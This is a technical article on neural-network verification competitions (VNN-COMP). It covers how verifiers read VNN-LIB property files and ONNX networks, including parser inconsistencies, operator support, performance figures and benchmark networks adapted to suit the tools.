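For the ACAS Xu instance above, VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results* record that nnenum answered "holds", the 2021 word for *unsat*, after 7.4 seconds, or 6.4 without its startup time. Four other tools proved the property in 10.5 to 64.8 seconds, and six ran out of time. Such differences would have meant little in 2020, but in 2021 every tool started from the same two files and ran on machines of similar cost.

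The interface requires a tool to start afresh for every instance, which adds time. Startup took 0.2 seconds for Marabou and 52.2 seconds for RPM, a tool from Stanford, so the organisers measured each tool's startup time on trivial networks and subtracted it. Brix and colleagues point out that people usually check many properties of one network, so in normal use a verifier could load the network once. Reading the property file adds a little more time for each instance. In tests by TorchVNNLIB's developer, reading a typical file took about 152 milliseconds, against 1.4 milliseconds for the same property in a binary format.

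The 2021 interface also lacked a format for counterexamples, so a tool could report a violation without giving the input that caused it. When tools disagreed, the organisers had to choose between a majority vote and discounting a lone dissenter, and third place partly depended on that choice. In 2022 they added an output format, which Müller and colleagues describe as similar to VNN-LIB. For the two-input example, the tool would report 0.2 for `X_0` and −0.1 for `X_1`, and anyone could run those values through the network to check the violation.

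### Who took part

Twelve teams entered, and the competition had nine benchmarks, one of them unscored:

| Tool | Institutions | Took part in 2020 | Benchmarks in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Columbia, UCLA | no | 9 |
| VeriNet | Imperial College London | yes | 9 |
| ERAN | ETH Zurich, University of Illinois | yes | 9 |
| OVAL | Oxford | yes | 8 |
| Marabou | Hebrew University, Stanford, Amazon, NRI Secure | no | 7 |
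| NNV | Vanderbilt | yes | 6 |
| DNNF | Virginia | no | 5 |
| nnenum | Stony Brook | yes | 4 |
| Debona | RWTH Aachen | no | 4 |
| Venus | Imperial College London | yes | 3 |
| NV.jl | Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern | no | 2 |
| RPM | Stanford | no | 1 |

α,β-CROWN won, with VeriNet second. All three organisers had a tool of their own in the competition (nnenum, NV.jl and NNV), which is one reason to want public files and scripts that others can rerun. None of the three finished higher than eighth.

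Earlier that year, Shriver and colleagues surveyed 13 verifiers and found that none took VNN-LIB files as input. The nnenum and NV.jl teams both report adding VNN-LIB support for the competition, and NV.jl needed ONNX support too. The DNNV team also built DNNF, which only searches for counterexamples and uses DNNV to load its problems. The organisers later removed RPM's results on a second benchmark because of a bug in its new VNN-LIB parser.

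### What the organisers credited to the formats

Bak and colleagues hope that a common input format will make it easier for companies to use the tools, and they note that the benchmarks and scripts are open for anyone to replicate. They also report clear progress in speed and scale on the two benchmarks carried over from 2020, but they can't tell how much of it came from better algorithms and how much from better hardware. Looking back after the 2022 competition, Brix and colleagues say more confidently that the standard input and output formats, together with automated installation, have made verification methods more accessible.

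I read the figures on benchmark coverage as evidence that shared files made results comparable, but only weak evidence that they made tools more versatile. The average tool ran on 3 benchmarks in 2020, 5.5 in 2021 and 7.3 in 2022, but the number of benchmarks also grew, from 5 to 9 to 13. The share that the average tool covered therefore stayed roughly flat, at 60%, 61% and 56%. This may hide some improvement, because the new benchmarks included more demanding networks.

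Supporting the formats also takes work. In 2021, 15 tools registered and 13 took part, counting a simple generator of random tests. In 2022, 18 registered and 11 took part. Brix and colleagues suspect that many teams could not manage the effort of supporting both the formats and such a variety of benchmarks. They single out parsing large VNN-LIB files and converting ONNX files as time-consuming, and recommend that teams share open-source code for both.

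### CoCoNet

Demarchi and colleagues published their description of VNN-LIB together with CoCoNet, a graphical editor for people who want to verify a network without learning the language in detail. CoCoNet produces only the shared format and relies on the verifiers to read it, whereas DNNV translates a problem into each verifier's own format.

In the demonstration, the user builds the cruise control network from scratch, starting with one block for the input and one for the output, then adding two hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLU units and a final layer with a single output. CoCoNet exports the network to PyTorch for training and imports the trained version. The user then attaches a property, either by filling in limits in a form or by typing SMT-LIB directly, and saves the network as an `.onnx` file and the property as an `.smt2` file. The 2023 version could also open existing ONNX and PyTorch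 networks, and support for TensorFlow, Keras and NNET files was planned. In 2025 the VNN-COMP website still recommended CoCoNet, alongside a Python parser for VNN-LIB by David Shriver.

CoCoNet can also check from the command line whether an ONNX file complies with the VNN-LIB standard. The standard here covers networks as well as properties and permits 21 ONNX operators. Demarchi and colleagues chose them to cover most of the competition's networks and left out operators whose meaning they considered not clear enough. They also left out residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, and planned to add them later. The competition had included a benchmark of residual networks since 2021, so some of its files did not comply with the standard.

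## How tools came to read the same property file differently

VNN-LIB 1.0 never had a formal grammar defining which files are valid. It had no standard parser either, so each team wrote its own code to read property files. Ladner and colleagues say the tools ended up accepting slightly different syntax, while Roy and colleagues describe "mutually incompatible variants". Cordeiro and colleagues point out that users also found it hard to check whether a file was valid.

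SMT-LIB defines what `and`, `or` and `<=` mean, but not how much of SMT-LIB a verifier has to support or how the variables correspond to the network's inputs. A tool that supports too little usually rejects the file, so the user finds out. But if two tools match variables to inputs differently, both load the file and solve different problems.

### Conditions that some tools reject

SMT-LIB allows all five of these assertions, given suitable declarations:

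```
(assert (< Y_0 Y_1))                          ; strict inequality
(assert (<= X_0 (- 0.1)))                     ; at most -0.1
(assert (<= (ite (>= Y_0 Y_1) Y_1 Y_0) 0.5))  ; lower score at most 0.5
(assert (<= X_0-2-1 0.5))                     ; one element of a 3-D input
(assert (<= Y_0 X_0))                         ; output against input
```

The core of *TorchVNNLIB*'s parser, as printed in its documentation, can't convert any of them. It doesn't support `<` or `ite`, and it accepts `-` only with two operands. It also requires a single whole number after `X_`, which rules out the notation in the fourth line, although Demarchi and colleagues recommend it. The parser can read the fifth assertion, but the converted files can't store it, because their table of output conditions has no columns for the inputs. The developer reports converting all 1,000 property files from the 2024 competition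 without an error, so such conditions must be rare in practice, unless the full program handles more than the printed code.

The second assertion shows that VNN-LIB 1.0 was not quite a subset of SMT-LIB. Competition files contain `-0.1`, which a strict SMT-LIB parser would read as a variable name.

Other tools accepted more. DNNV's VNN-LIB parser added support for `ite` in June 2021, according to the release notes in *dlshriver/DNNV* (2021). Bak and colleagues record that the DNNF team listed direct comparisons between inputs and outputs among its tool's strengths that year. A benchmark author who tested files only with these tools could easily have produced some that other verifiers would reject.

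Whether an inequality is strict matters when two outputs can tie. In the two-input classifier of the previous section, at a radius of 0.35, the classes tie at one corner of the allowed region and class 0 scores higher everywhere else, so the query is *sat* with `(<= Y_0 Y_1)` and *unsat* with `(< Y_0 Y_1)`.

When David Shriver entered his tool Agate in the 2026 competition, its custom parser did not support strict inequality. Agate finished last of 13 tools, though Shriver partly blames a bug in how it prepared counterexamples. By then VNN-LIB 2.0, with a formal grammar and ready-made parsers, had been out for seven months, but developers still had to implement what the grammar specified.

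A tool can also replace `<` with `<=`. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug delivery system, encountered this with Marabou, which cannot handle strict inequality. The study generated its queries with Vehicle, a higher-level specification language. One property required the network's output $y$ to be non-negative, so a violation is $y < 0$. The replacement changes the query to $y \le 0$, so an output of exactly 0 also counts as a violation.

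*Vancomycert* calls this replacement unsound. It is nevertheless sound in the sense used for verifiers, because if no input satisfies the looser query, none satisfies the strict one. An *unsat* result therefore still proves the property, although a *sat* result can be wrong. The study instead changed the property, requiring a strictly positive output and treating anything below a small threshold as zero.

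Sources also disagree about whether 1.0 allowed weighted sums such as $2y_0 - 1.5y_1 \ge 3$. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic constraints. Cordeiro and colleagues, in a paper that shares four authors with the first, call it a subset of QF_LRA, SMT-LIB's name for linear real arithmetic without quantifiers. These two statements can be reconciled, since a subset need not include sums. But 2.0 has addition, subtraction and multiplication, and Roy and colleagues write that 1.0 had the same arithmetic operations.

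The statement by Ladner and colleagues can't be literally true, since `(<= Y_0 Y_1)` is already a linear constraint. They may have been describing what many parsers supported. Without a grammar, nobody could settle whether the format allowed weighted sums, so a benchmark author could only try one and see which tools accepted it.

### Files that load with the wrong meaning

The numbering of multi-dimensional inputs is the clearest potential source of silent errors, because the text and the formula in Demarchi and colleagues' paper give different orders. In a colour image with 3 channels, 32 rows and 32 columns, `X_1` is the first channel's value for the second pixel in the top row according to the text, but the second channel's value for the top-left pixel according to the formula. A property file also doesn't record the input's shape. Its 3,072 variables fit an image with the channels either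 first or last. Someone who re-exported the network in the other layout could still load the old property file, but its limits would apply to the wrong elements. These errors are possible but have not been reported.

A parser could also misread paired conditions, though this example is hypothetical too. In the sketch of the database benchmark, a violation is either a key between 0 and 1 with a position of at least 5, or a key between 1 and 2 with a position of at least 9. If a parser collected the input ranges and output conditions separately, then combined every range with every condition, it would get four cases instead of two. One of the extra cases is a key between 1 and 2 with a position of at least 5, so a network that correctly returns 7 for the key 1.5 would appear to violate the property.

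The sample loop in TorchVNNLIB's documentation for checking converted files wrongly reports the property as verified as soon as the verifier succeeds on one alternative. In a competition file, the alternatives are different ways to violate the property, so the verifier has to rule out all of them. For the image of a 3, the loop could report robustness after the verifier has shown only that the score for 0 never reaches the score for 3, leaving the other eight digits unchecked. The error comes from the same reversed reading of the format that appears in the documentation's prose.

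The clearest case in the competition itself is from 2021, when the organisers removed some of RPM's results because of a bug in its VNN-LIB parser. A similar problem arose with result files in 2024. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), NeuralSAT and CORA identified *sat* and *unsat* instances correctly but were penalised for writing their results in a slightly different format from the one expected. The rules described the format, but the teams missed the problem because the answers looked right at submission and the scoring program ran only later. The organisers planned to describe the format in more detail, run the scoring program at submission, and give badly formatted results zero points instead of a penalty.

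### From nested conditions to a list of boxes

When a file contains `or`, the usual output of a VNN-LIB parser is a list of boxes $B_i$ (a box being one set of input limits), each with a list of alternative output conditions. One alternative consists of a matrix $A_{ij}$ and a vector $b_{ij}$, and the query asks whether some input $x$ satisfies

$$\bigvee_i \Big( x \in B_i \;\wedge\; \bigvee_j A_{ij}\, f(x) \le b_{ij} \Big).$$

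This form can't store every condition exactly. For example, `(<= X_0 X_1)` cuts a square of allowed inputs into two triangles, and no finite list of boxes covers a triangle exactly.

Competition files were meant to be close to this form already. Bak and colleagues mention only "simple disjunctions" on the inputs and outputs in 2021, and Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 files as disjunctions over conjunctions. TorchVNNLIB's developer sorted the 1,000 files from 2024 into types:

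| Structure | Files |
|---|---|
| no `or` | 580 |
| `or` in the output conditions only | 245 |
| `or` in the input conditions only | 92 |
| separate `or`s for inputs and outputs | 34 |
| one `or` around complete cases, as in the database example | 21 |
| deeper nesting or unusual conditions | 28 |

These counts are probably rough. The same documentation describes the nn4sys benchmark as "nonlinear systems verification", although its best-known networks index databases.

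To handle arbitrary nesting, a parser can expand the formula into disjunctive normal form, an "or" of "and"s. The expansion can be very large. Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the file adds three assertions:

```
(assert (or (<= X_0 0.1) (>= X_0 0.9)))
(assert (or (<= X_1 0.1) (>= X_1 0.9)))
(assert (or (<= X_2 0.1) (>= X_2 0.9)))
```

Each input now has two possible ranges, which makes $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ boxes. If the output condition has nine wrong labels, there are 72 smaller problems. Every further line of this kind doubles the number of boxes, so ten lines give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. In general, assertions with $m_1, \dots, m_k$ alternatives take space proportional to $m_1 + \dots + m_k$ in the file but can produce $m_1 \times \dots \times m_k$ cases.

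A better parser could not merge the eight boxes, because they are the corners of a cube and any box containing two of them would also contain forbidden points in between. The number of boxes grows because of the target form, so avoiding that growth means keeping the "or" in some other way. Agate turns the network and the whole query into a single model that combines all the smaller problems. Other tools can't accept an "or" at all. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* explains that verifiers' query formats often lack it, so one property may have to become many queries.

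### Three parsers and their speed

Stanley Bak, one of the competition's organisers, wrote an example parser for entrants. David Shriver's Python package *vnnlib* aims to accept everything Bak's parser accepted and more, and it returns the result in the same format. A team could switch by changing one import line.

The broader support made parsing somewhat slower. An early description on PyPI, the Python package index, says that the package was slower than the scripts it replaced, while a later one says this was true only for some large files. Neither gives timings. The package could also save its output so that a tool would not have to parse the same file again.

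According to PyPI's *VNN-LIB Python*, versions of the `vnnlib` package numbered 1.0 read VNN-LIB 2.0, and version 0.0.1 reads VNN-LIB 1.0. An old script that installs the latest `vnnlib` will therefore get a parser for the newer language.

TorchVNNLIB takes the idea of saving the output further. It recognises the common types of file by their text patterns and extracts the numbers directly, and it uses a slower general parser for the rest. It then saves the result as PyTorch or NumPy arrays. The developer's own timings, per file, are:

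| Step | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| parsing the text with an unnamed baseline | 152 |
| complete conversion of an ACAS Xu file to PyTorch format | 23.1 |
| reading with the general parser | 12.5 |
| reading by pattern matching | 0.8 |
| loading a converted NumPy file | 2.1 |
| loading a converted PyTorch file | 1.4 |

TorchVNNLIB's developer claims that loading a converted file is about 100 times faster than parsing text (1.4 milliseconds against 152). But TorchVNNLIB reads the text, converts it and saves the result in about 23 milliseconds. If the files are comparable, most of the 152 milliseconds came from the baseline parser and not from the use of text. Loading a converted file is about 16 times faster than TorchVNNLIB's own conversion.

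Parsing time matters little for small networks. At 152 milliseconds each, parsing the property files for all 186 ACAS Xu instances would take 28 seconds, compared with time limits that add up to almost six hours. Image benchmarks need much longer files, because each input takes about three lines, one to declare it and two to set its limits. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness file for 792 inputs that runs to a couple of thousand lines. At three lines per input, a network in the 2026 competition with about 150,000 inputs would need some 450,000 lines.

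Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, reports that the official 2.0 parsers are between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers. This is again a developer's own figure, but the wide range suggests that speed depended heavily on how each team wrote its parser.

Testing whether a 1.0 parser was correct was harder than timing it. TorchVNNLIB's developer ran 972 files through both the pattern matching and the general parser, and the results matched exactly. This test would catch a mistake in one of the two methods, but not a misunderstanding of the format that they shared. For the more complex files, the developer used hand-written cases and compared the results with α,β-CROWN's parser. There was no grammar to test against, so agreement with another team's parser was about the best evidence available, though that parser might have had the same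 misunderstanding.

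## Which ONNX networks the verifiers can load

Even with a correct property file, a user gets no answer if the verifier can't load the network. Verifiers can fail to load valid ONNX files that run in ONNX Runtime, the program that executes networks for the competition. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) puts the number of ONNX operators at 193, whereas the VNN-LIB standard that Demarchi and colleagues described permits only 21.

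### A bounding rule for every operator

ONNX Runtime applies each operator $g$ to a single tensor, but a verifier has to start from a set $S$ of possible tensors and find a set $T$ that contains every result, so that $g(S) \subseteq T$. Each operator needs its own rule for computing $T$, and a verifier usually can't use a network that contains even one operator without a rule.

For linear operators, such as a convolution with stored weights, executing the operator is actually enough. Suppose the set consists of points $c + a_1 v_1 + \dots + a_k v_k$, with some limits on the coefficients $a_i$. Then

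$$g\Big(c + \sum_i a_i v_i\Big) = g(c) + \sum_i a_i\,\big(g(v_i) - g(0)\big),$$

so running $g$ on $c$, on zero and on each $v_i$ gives the new set exactly. The verifier nnenum represents sets in this way. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it handles all the linear layers that ONNX Runtime supports.

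Relu is the easiest nonlinear case. If $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$, its output lies between $\max(0, l)$ and $\max(0, u)$, and both limits are exact. Many verifiers also keep track of how the output depends on the input. When $l < 0 < u$, they can use the lower bounds $0$ and $x$ and the upper bound

$$\max(0, x) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(x - l)}{u - l}.$$

With $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, the upper bound is $0.75(x + 1)$, which is too high by 0.75 at $x = 0$ and by less elsewhere. Splitting the range at 0 removes the error, because Relu is a straight line on each side. This makes complete verification of ReLU networks possible. In 2025, the developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, claimed completeness only for such networks.

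Multiplying two values that both depend on the input is harder. If $x$ and $y$ each lie between 0 and 1, the best linear bounds are

$$\max(0,\; x + y - 1) \;\le\; xy \;\le\; \min(x, y).$$

At $x = y = 0.5$ the product is 0.25, but the bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.5. Splitting helps less than it does with Relu, because halving both ranges divides the largest error by four but no finite number of splits brings it to zero. A verifier can therefore prove a property that holds with some margin, but it may never prove one that holds with no margin.

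A verifier can correctly list MatMul as supported and still fail on a transformer, because the operator has two uses. An ordinary linear layer uses MatMul to multiply its input by stored weights, but a transformer's attention layers also use it to multiply two tensors that both depend on the network's input.

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

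Each softmax output depends on every input. With two scores between 0 and 1, each output lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A verifier that stores only these limits no longer records that the outputs add up to 1, and allows any sum from 0.54 to 1.46. The bounds are looser still if the verifier bounds the exponentials, their sum and the division one after another. The numerator is then between 1 and 2.72 and the denominator between 2 and 5.44, so the upper bound on a probability is 1.36. Both methods are sound, but the second cannot prove that a probability stays below 1.

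If Softmax is the last operator and the property only compares classes, a verifier can drop it, because it never changes the order of the scores. This doesn't work for a Softmax in the middle of a network, where transformers use it.

A Slice node keeps part of a tensor, for example the first $k$ rows. If the file stores $k$ as a constant, slicing is trivial because the verifier only has to copy some limits. But the network might compute $k$ from the input, for example as the number of objects it has detected in an image, and slicing can then be close to impossible for a verifier. ONNX Runtime can still run this network, because $k$ is one number for any one image. Over a set of images, $k$ might be anything from 2 to 7, so the output has no single shape and row 5 exists for only some of the images. A verifier could treat each value of $k$ as a separate case, but every later layer would then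 have to work with several shapes.

### Obstacles in the file itself

Changes between opsets can make an operator harder to support. Up to opset 9, the start and end indices of a Slice were fixed attributes of the node. Since opset 10 they have been inputs, which another node can compute, so a verifier has to check whether they are constant.

Some opset changes alter what an operator computes. Before opset 13, Softmax on a tensor of shape [1, 2, 3] normalised all six numbers together by default, whereas it now normalises each row of three separately. A verifier that ignored the opset number would load the file and analyse a different function. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) therefore identifies an ONNX operator by both its name and its version. *TorchLean* (2026), which brings neural networks into the proof assistant Lean, also warns that the function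 a verifier analyses may differ from the trained network, because most verifiers interpret the exported file outside the training framework.

Keeping up with new ONNX opsets is a lot of work for a small team. CAISAR, the platform that passes problems on to several verifiers, has its own internal format for networks, which in 2025 covered a subset of opset 13. By version 1.22, ONNX had reached opset 27. Support is also partial in some tools other than verifiers. According to ST's *MCU*, the documentation for a tool that prepares networks for microcontrollers, the tool handles only some operators from opsets 7 to 27. A user can try to convert a file to another opset. LF AI & Data, the foundation behind ONNX, describes helpers for upgrading old models to newer versions, but someone with a new network and an older verifier needs to downgrade the network.

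Exporters may also represent the same operation differently. One file may flatten a tensor with a single Flatten node, while another uses a chain of nodes that reads the input's shape, extracts some dimensions, multiplies them and passes the result to Reshape. That result is constant when the input size is fixed, but the verifier has to recognize this, or it will treat the shape as input-dependent.

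The program *SlimONNX* simplifies exported graphs to make them easier to analyse, because ordinary optimisers aim for fast execution instead. Its developer reports that the simplification worked on all the VNN-COMP 2024 benchmarks, but this doesn't guarantee that any given verifier accepts the simplified graphs.

Many verifiers run on PyTorch, so they need the ONNX network converted back to PyTorch. The same developer's *TorchONNX* does this. Its documentation says that export from PyTorch to ONNX is well supported, but describes the tools for the reverse conversion as a "fragmented landscape".

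A successful load also does not prove that a file follows the ONNX specification. According to ONNX, loading a file does not run the official checker, and even a validated model may contain nodes that break the specification.

The batch dimension, which lets a network process several inputs at once, also often causes trouble. An exported image classifier might accept the shape [1, 3, 32, 32], or [N, 3, 32, 32] with N left open. A verifier that works on one input can set N to 1, but many of the faster tools use branch and bound on a graphics processor and handle, say, 64 subproblems together. If the exporter has written a Reshape to exactly [1, 3072], the network runs correctly on one image but fails on a batch of 64.

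NNV, the MATLAB verifier from Vanderbilt University, shows how much of this can fall to the user. NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* gives two ways to import a network. The recommended one uses MATLAB's own importer and then converts the result to NNV's format, while the other uses a dedicated converter, `onnx2nnv`. With MATLAB's importer, the examples specify the order of the input's dimensions:

| Setting | Dimensions | Typical input |
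|---|---|---|
| `BC` | batch, channels | a flat list of measurements |
| `BCSS` | batch, channels, two spatial dimensions | an image |
| `BCSSS` | batch, channels, three spatial dimensions | a 3-D scan |

The ONNX file can't always supply this information, because a shape such as [1, 3, 32, 32] is only a list of numbers.

MATLAB also stores arrays with the first index changing fastest, the opposite of ONNX's row-major order, so a property's limits for an image need rearranging to match the pixels. The manual example in NNV's documentation doesn't show this step and builds the input set directly from the limits.

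### What the tools covered in 2026

Ladner and colleagues print each team's own description of its tool and count the benchmarks it took part in. Six of the 13 tools show the range:

| Tool | Networks it handles, according to its developers | Benchmarks | Instances solved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | no list given | 25 | 3,108 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | general graphs, including recurrent networks and transformers; ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, trigonometric functions, pooling | 24 | 3,164 | 1 |
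| PyRAT | fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks; ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, floor | 24 | 2,679 | 3 |
| Agate | most common ONNX operators, but no output shapes that depend on the input | 18 | 254 | 13 |
| Bright | fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU | 11 | 2,048 | 7 |
| SobolBox | any network, since it only runs it | 11 | 559 | 12 |

The other seven entered between 12 and 22 benchmarks. The numbers of solved instances and the rankings are for the regular track, the main part of the competition.

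The three leading tools also entered the most benchmarks, but among the remaining tools, the number of benchmarks entered is only weakly linked to the number of instances solved. Bright, from the University of Kent, solved more instances than NNV, CORA and n2v, which all entered more benchmarks. Bright supports few operators, but these are enough for a large part of the competition because many benchmarks use only ReLU networks. Agate's low total is mostly due to its invalid counterexamples, not missing operators.

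The counts are a poor measure of what a tool can load. SobolBox, for example, treats the network as a black box and only computes outputs for chosen inputs, so it needs no bounding rules and could in principle run anything that ONNX Runtime can. Yet it ties with Bright for last place in this count. Its sampling method stops at 21,201 input dimensions, but in the regular track only the VGGNet16 benchmark has networks with more inputs. The other absences must have different causes, such as time limits, expected results or the developer's choice. Teams also have a reason to skip a benchmark if they don't trust their own bounds, because the scoring deducts 150 points for a wrong answer but none for an absence.

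The counts are also inconsistent. Ladner and colleagues say that these statistics cover the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks, but they credit Vibecheck with 25. Agate's team lists 17 benchmarks, but the tool is credited with 18. CORA's team lists 19, of which 17 were in the regular track, but the tool is credited with 13. SuperSimple entered every benchmark and is credited with 17. Elsewhere in the results, the organisers leave out a tool that timed out on every instance of a benchmark. A similar rule may explain the low counts, but it would not explain the high ones.

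Comparing the lists across years can also mislead. CORA's list grew from nine benchmarks in 2025 to 19 in 2026, which suggests progress. The nnenum team listed the same 12 in both years, even though the tool gained some support for residual connections in between.

Vibecheck is a new verifier that developers at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It had no incorrect results. Small teams used to support only a few operators, partly because writing bounding rules and import code for dozens took so much work. Vibecheck is good evidence that this now takes much less work. However, many of the networks had been public since earlier competitions, so the result shows coverage of those networks and not of ONNX in general.

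A verifier may also load networks that it can't verify. pyNeVer's *Command-line interface* states that this Python verifier can convert every layer type in the VNN-LIB standard but can verify only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU.

### A database of capabilities

Users could find out more directly which networks a verifier can load if verifiers listed what they support. VNN-LIB 2.0, as Daggitt announced, includes a standard command-line interface through which verifiers can report their capabilities. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* builds on this with scripts that install each registered verifier, run its `supports` command, store the output and delete the verifier.

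To add a verifier, its developer submits an installation script and a short description. An automated job then installs the tool and posts the capabilities it has found, so that everyone can see the future entry before it becomes part of the database. Each release of a verifier has its own directory, which makes it possible to see when a tool gained an operator. Users search with a small program:

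```
vnnfilter --arithmetic POLY --operators Conv
```

This search returns the verifiers whose stored capabilities include the convolution operator and the arithmetic type labelled `POLY`. Criteria the user leaves out do not affect the results.

The database is more useful than a participation count because it separates what a tool supports from what its team chose to enter. But developers report the entries themselves, and the scripts don't load a network to test them. Listing an operator by name can also leave out the differences described above, such as whether a Slice has fixed or computed limits. The database can include only verifiers with the new command line, which the 2026 competition did not yet require.

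### Networks changed to suit the tools

Benchmark authors know these limits and often adapt their networks before submitting them. In the mildest cases the function stays the same. A two-level lattice (TLL) network combines linear functions $\ell_i$ by taking minimums over selected groups $s_j$ and then the maximum of the results:

$$f(x) = \max_{j}\; \min_{i \in s_j}\; \ell_i(x).$$

Its natural graph has several parallel paths, but many tools accept only a single chain of fully connected layers. The benchmark's author, James Ferlez, therefore stacks the paths. Two parallel layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ become one layer with weights

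$$\begin{pmatrix} W_1 & 0 \\ 0 & W_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The output doesn't change, but half of the new matrix consists of zeros, and with 64 equal paths, 63/64 of it would be zeros. A verifier that stores every zero uses extra memory because it can't load the original graph structure. The largest networks in this benchmark have 67 million parameters, although they have only two inputs and one output.

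The database networks in the NN4Sys benchmark changed more. The original learned index is a cascade, in which a first network predicts which of several second-stage networks should handle a key. This switch was difficult or impossible for verifiers to support, so the benchmark instead uses one larger network trained to do the whole job. A proof about this network does not apply to the cascade, because the two are different functions.

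Ladner and colleagues describe several similar cases. The vision transformers in one benchmark have only two or three layers, and batch normalization takes the place of the usual layer normalization. Batch normalization reduces to an ordinary linear layer, whereas layer normalization computes

$$\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

with the mean and standard deviation of the current values, which means dividing by something that depends on the input. In the benchmark based on the object detector YOLOv2, a much smaller network replaces the main part of the original. In another, on the stability of a flying robot, a small ReLU network stands in for the equations of motion, so that no trigonometric functions remain. Benchmark authors have also moved parts of the property into the network, for a different reason: the property language could not express them.

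These changes are reasonable for a competition, since a benchmark that no tool can load can't be used to compare tools. But because of them, the participation figures overstate how many of the networks used in practice the verifiers can load. An unmodified detector or transformer exported to ONNX is likely to be harder to load than the table suggests.

### No formal semantics for ONNX

Even when a verifier supports an operator, its developers can't fully prove that their bounding rule is right, because a proof needs an exact definition of the operator and ONNX describes operators in prose. For example, it defines MatMul as a matrix product that behaves like the function of the same name in NumPy, a Python library. This definition doesn't specify the order in which to add the products, and the order can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then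 subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1.

ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, tests its computed bounds by running sample inputs through the network and checking that the results fall within them. This can expose a faulty rule for computing bounds, but not a misreading of the ONNX file that affects the sample runs and the bounds in the same way.

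In 2024 the ONNX community set up a working group for a Safety-Related Profile (SONNX) to define the semantics of a subset of ONNX. Its members include Airbus, Thales, the French research organisations ONERA and CEA, and the University of Minho. Aviation and similar industries need exact definitions for certification, where developers must show that the onboard software computes what the trained model specifies. In *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk, Jenn says the group wants to meet these needs without diverging from the ONNX standard.

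Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes two papers from the group's work, both accepted at 2026 conferences. The first specifies individual operators at two levels. The upper level gives the mathematical meaning, the lower level describes an implementation, and a machine-checked proof shows that the implementation matches the meaning. The proof tool can then produce C code from the lower level.

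The second paper does the same for whole graphs. Its upper level does not fix the order in which independent nodes run, and the proof shows that the implementation always produces a correct result. The company suggests using the resulting code as a trusted reference for testing faster programs. Verifier developers could also use it to check their reading of an operator, since code is more exact than prose.

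So far this covers a small part of ONNX. The public code for the first paper, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, specifies a limited set of operators, including addition and sigmoid, and its only example of a complete network is a logistic regression. Roy and colleagues note that as of 2026 the group had not announced a release date for the profile.

Even tools built around formal proof have to rely on some unverified code to read the input files. *TorchLean* uses a Python script to convert the ONNX and VNN-LIB files into a simpler format, and keeps only the later steps inside Lean. If the script misreads an operator, the proof that Lean checks will be correct, but for a different network from the one in the ONNX file.

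## Properties that had to be built into the network

VNN-LIB 1.0 describes one network with one input and one output. Some properties don't fit this, because they compare two runs of a network, relate the output to the input, or depend on physics that the language can't express. From 2022 onwards, benchmark authors got such properties into the competition by building part of the property into the network.

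Suppose some quantity $g(x, f(x))$, calculated from the network's input and output, must never exceed a limit $t$, and the property language can't express $g$. The author builds a larger network

$$F(x) = g(x, f(x))$$

and saves it as an ONNX file. The property file then only has to ask for an allowed $x$ with $F(x) > t$. DNNV does something similar when it adds two layers for a verifier with a limited property format, but DNNV starts from the original network and makes the change for each run. In the competition benchmarks, the altered network is the published file.

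### Limits that depend on the input

LinearizeNN, a benchmark that Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak proposed in 2024, needed the smallest change. According to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, the network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Two of its four inputs are the aircraft's position relative to the centre line and its heading error, and the other two account for changes in the surroundings. The first part of the network turns these four numbers into a camera image, and the second part, the controller, takes the image as input.

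Arjomandbigdeli and Bak had approximated this network with a set of linear models, each valid in one region. They wanted to prove that the network stays within a margin of the linear model:

$$Ax + b + u_{\text{low}} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; Ax + b + u_{\text{high}}.$$

The limits on the output depend on the input. In an invented example, the linear model is $0.5p + 0.1$, where the position $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and the network's output may differ from it by at most 0.05. Fixed limits on the output would have to run from 0.05 to 0.65 to cover the whole region. A network that returned 0.6 at $p = 0$ would satisfy them, although the linear model gives 0.1 there.

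The authors therefore added a skip connection, which carries the inputs past the network and places them next to its output. A linear layer after it can then combine the two. In the example it would compute

$$z = y - 0.5p - 0.1,$$

the distance between the network and the linear model. The output part of the property file needs only fixed numbers:

```
(assert (or (<= Y_0 -0.05) (>= Y_0 0.05)))
```

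(A distance of exactly 0.05 counts as a violation here.)

The paper attributes the change to a limitation of VNN-LIB. Only some tools accepted conditions that mix inputs and outputs, so changing the network was safer.

The verifier still has to track how $y$ depends on $p$. As with the toy network in the first section, plain interval arithmetic is too loose, and splitting the range of $p$ helps. Nine of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition solved all 60 instances, according to Ladner and colleagues, whereas the baseline SuperSimple, which doesn't split, solved 15.

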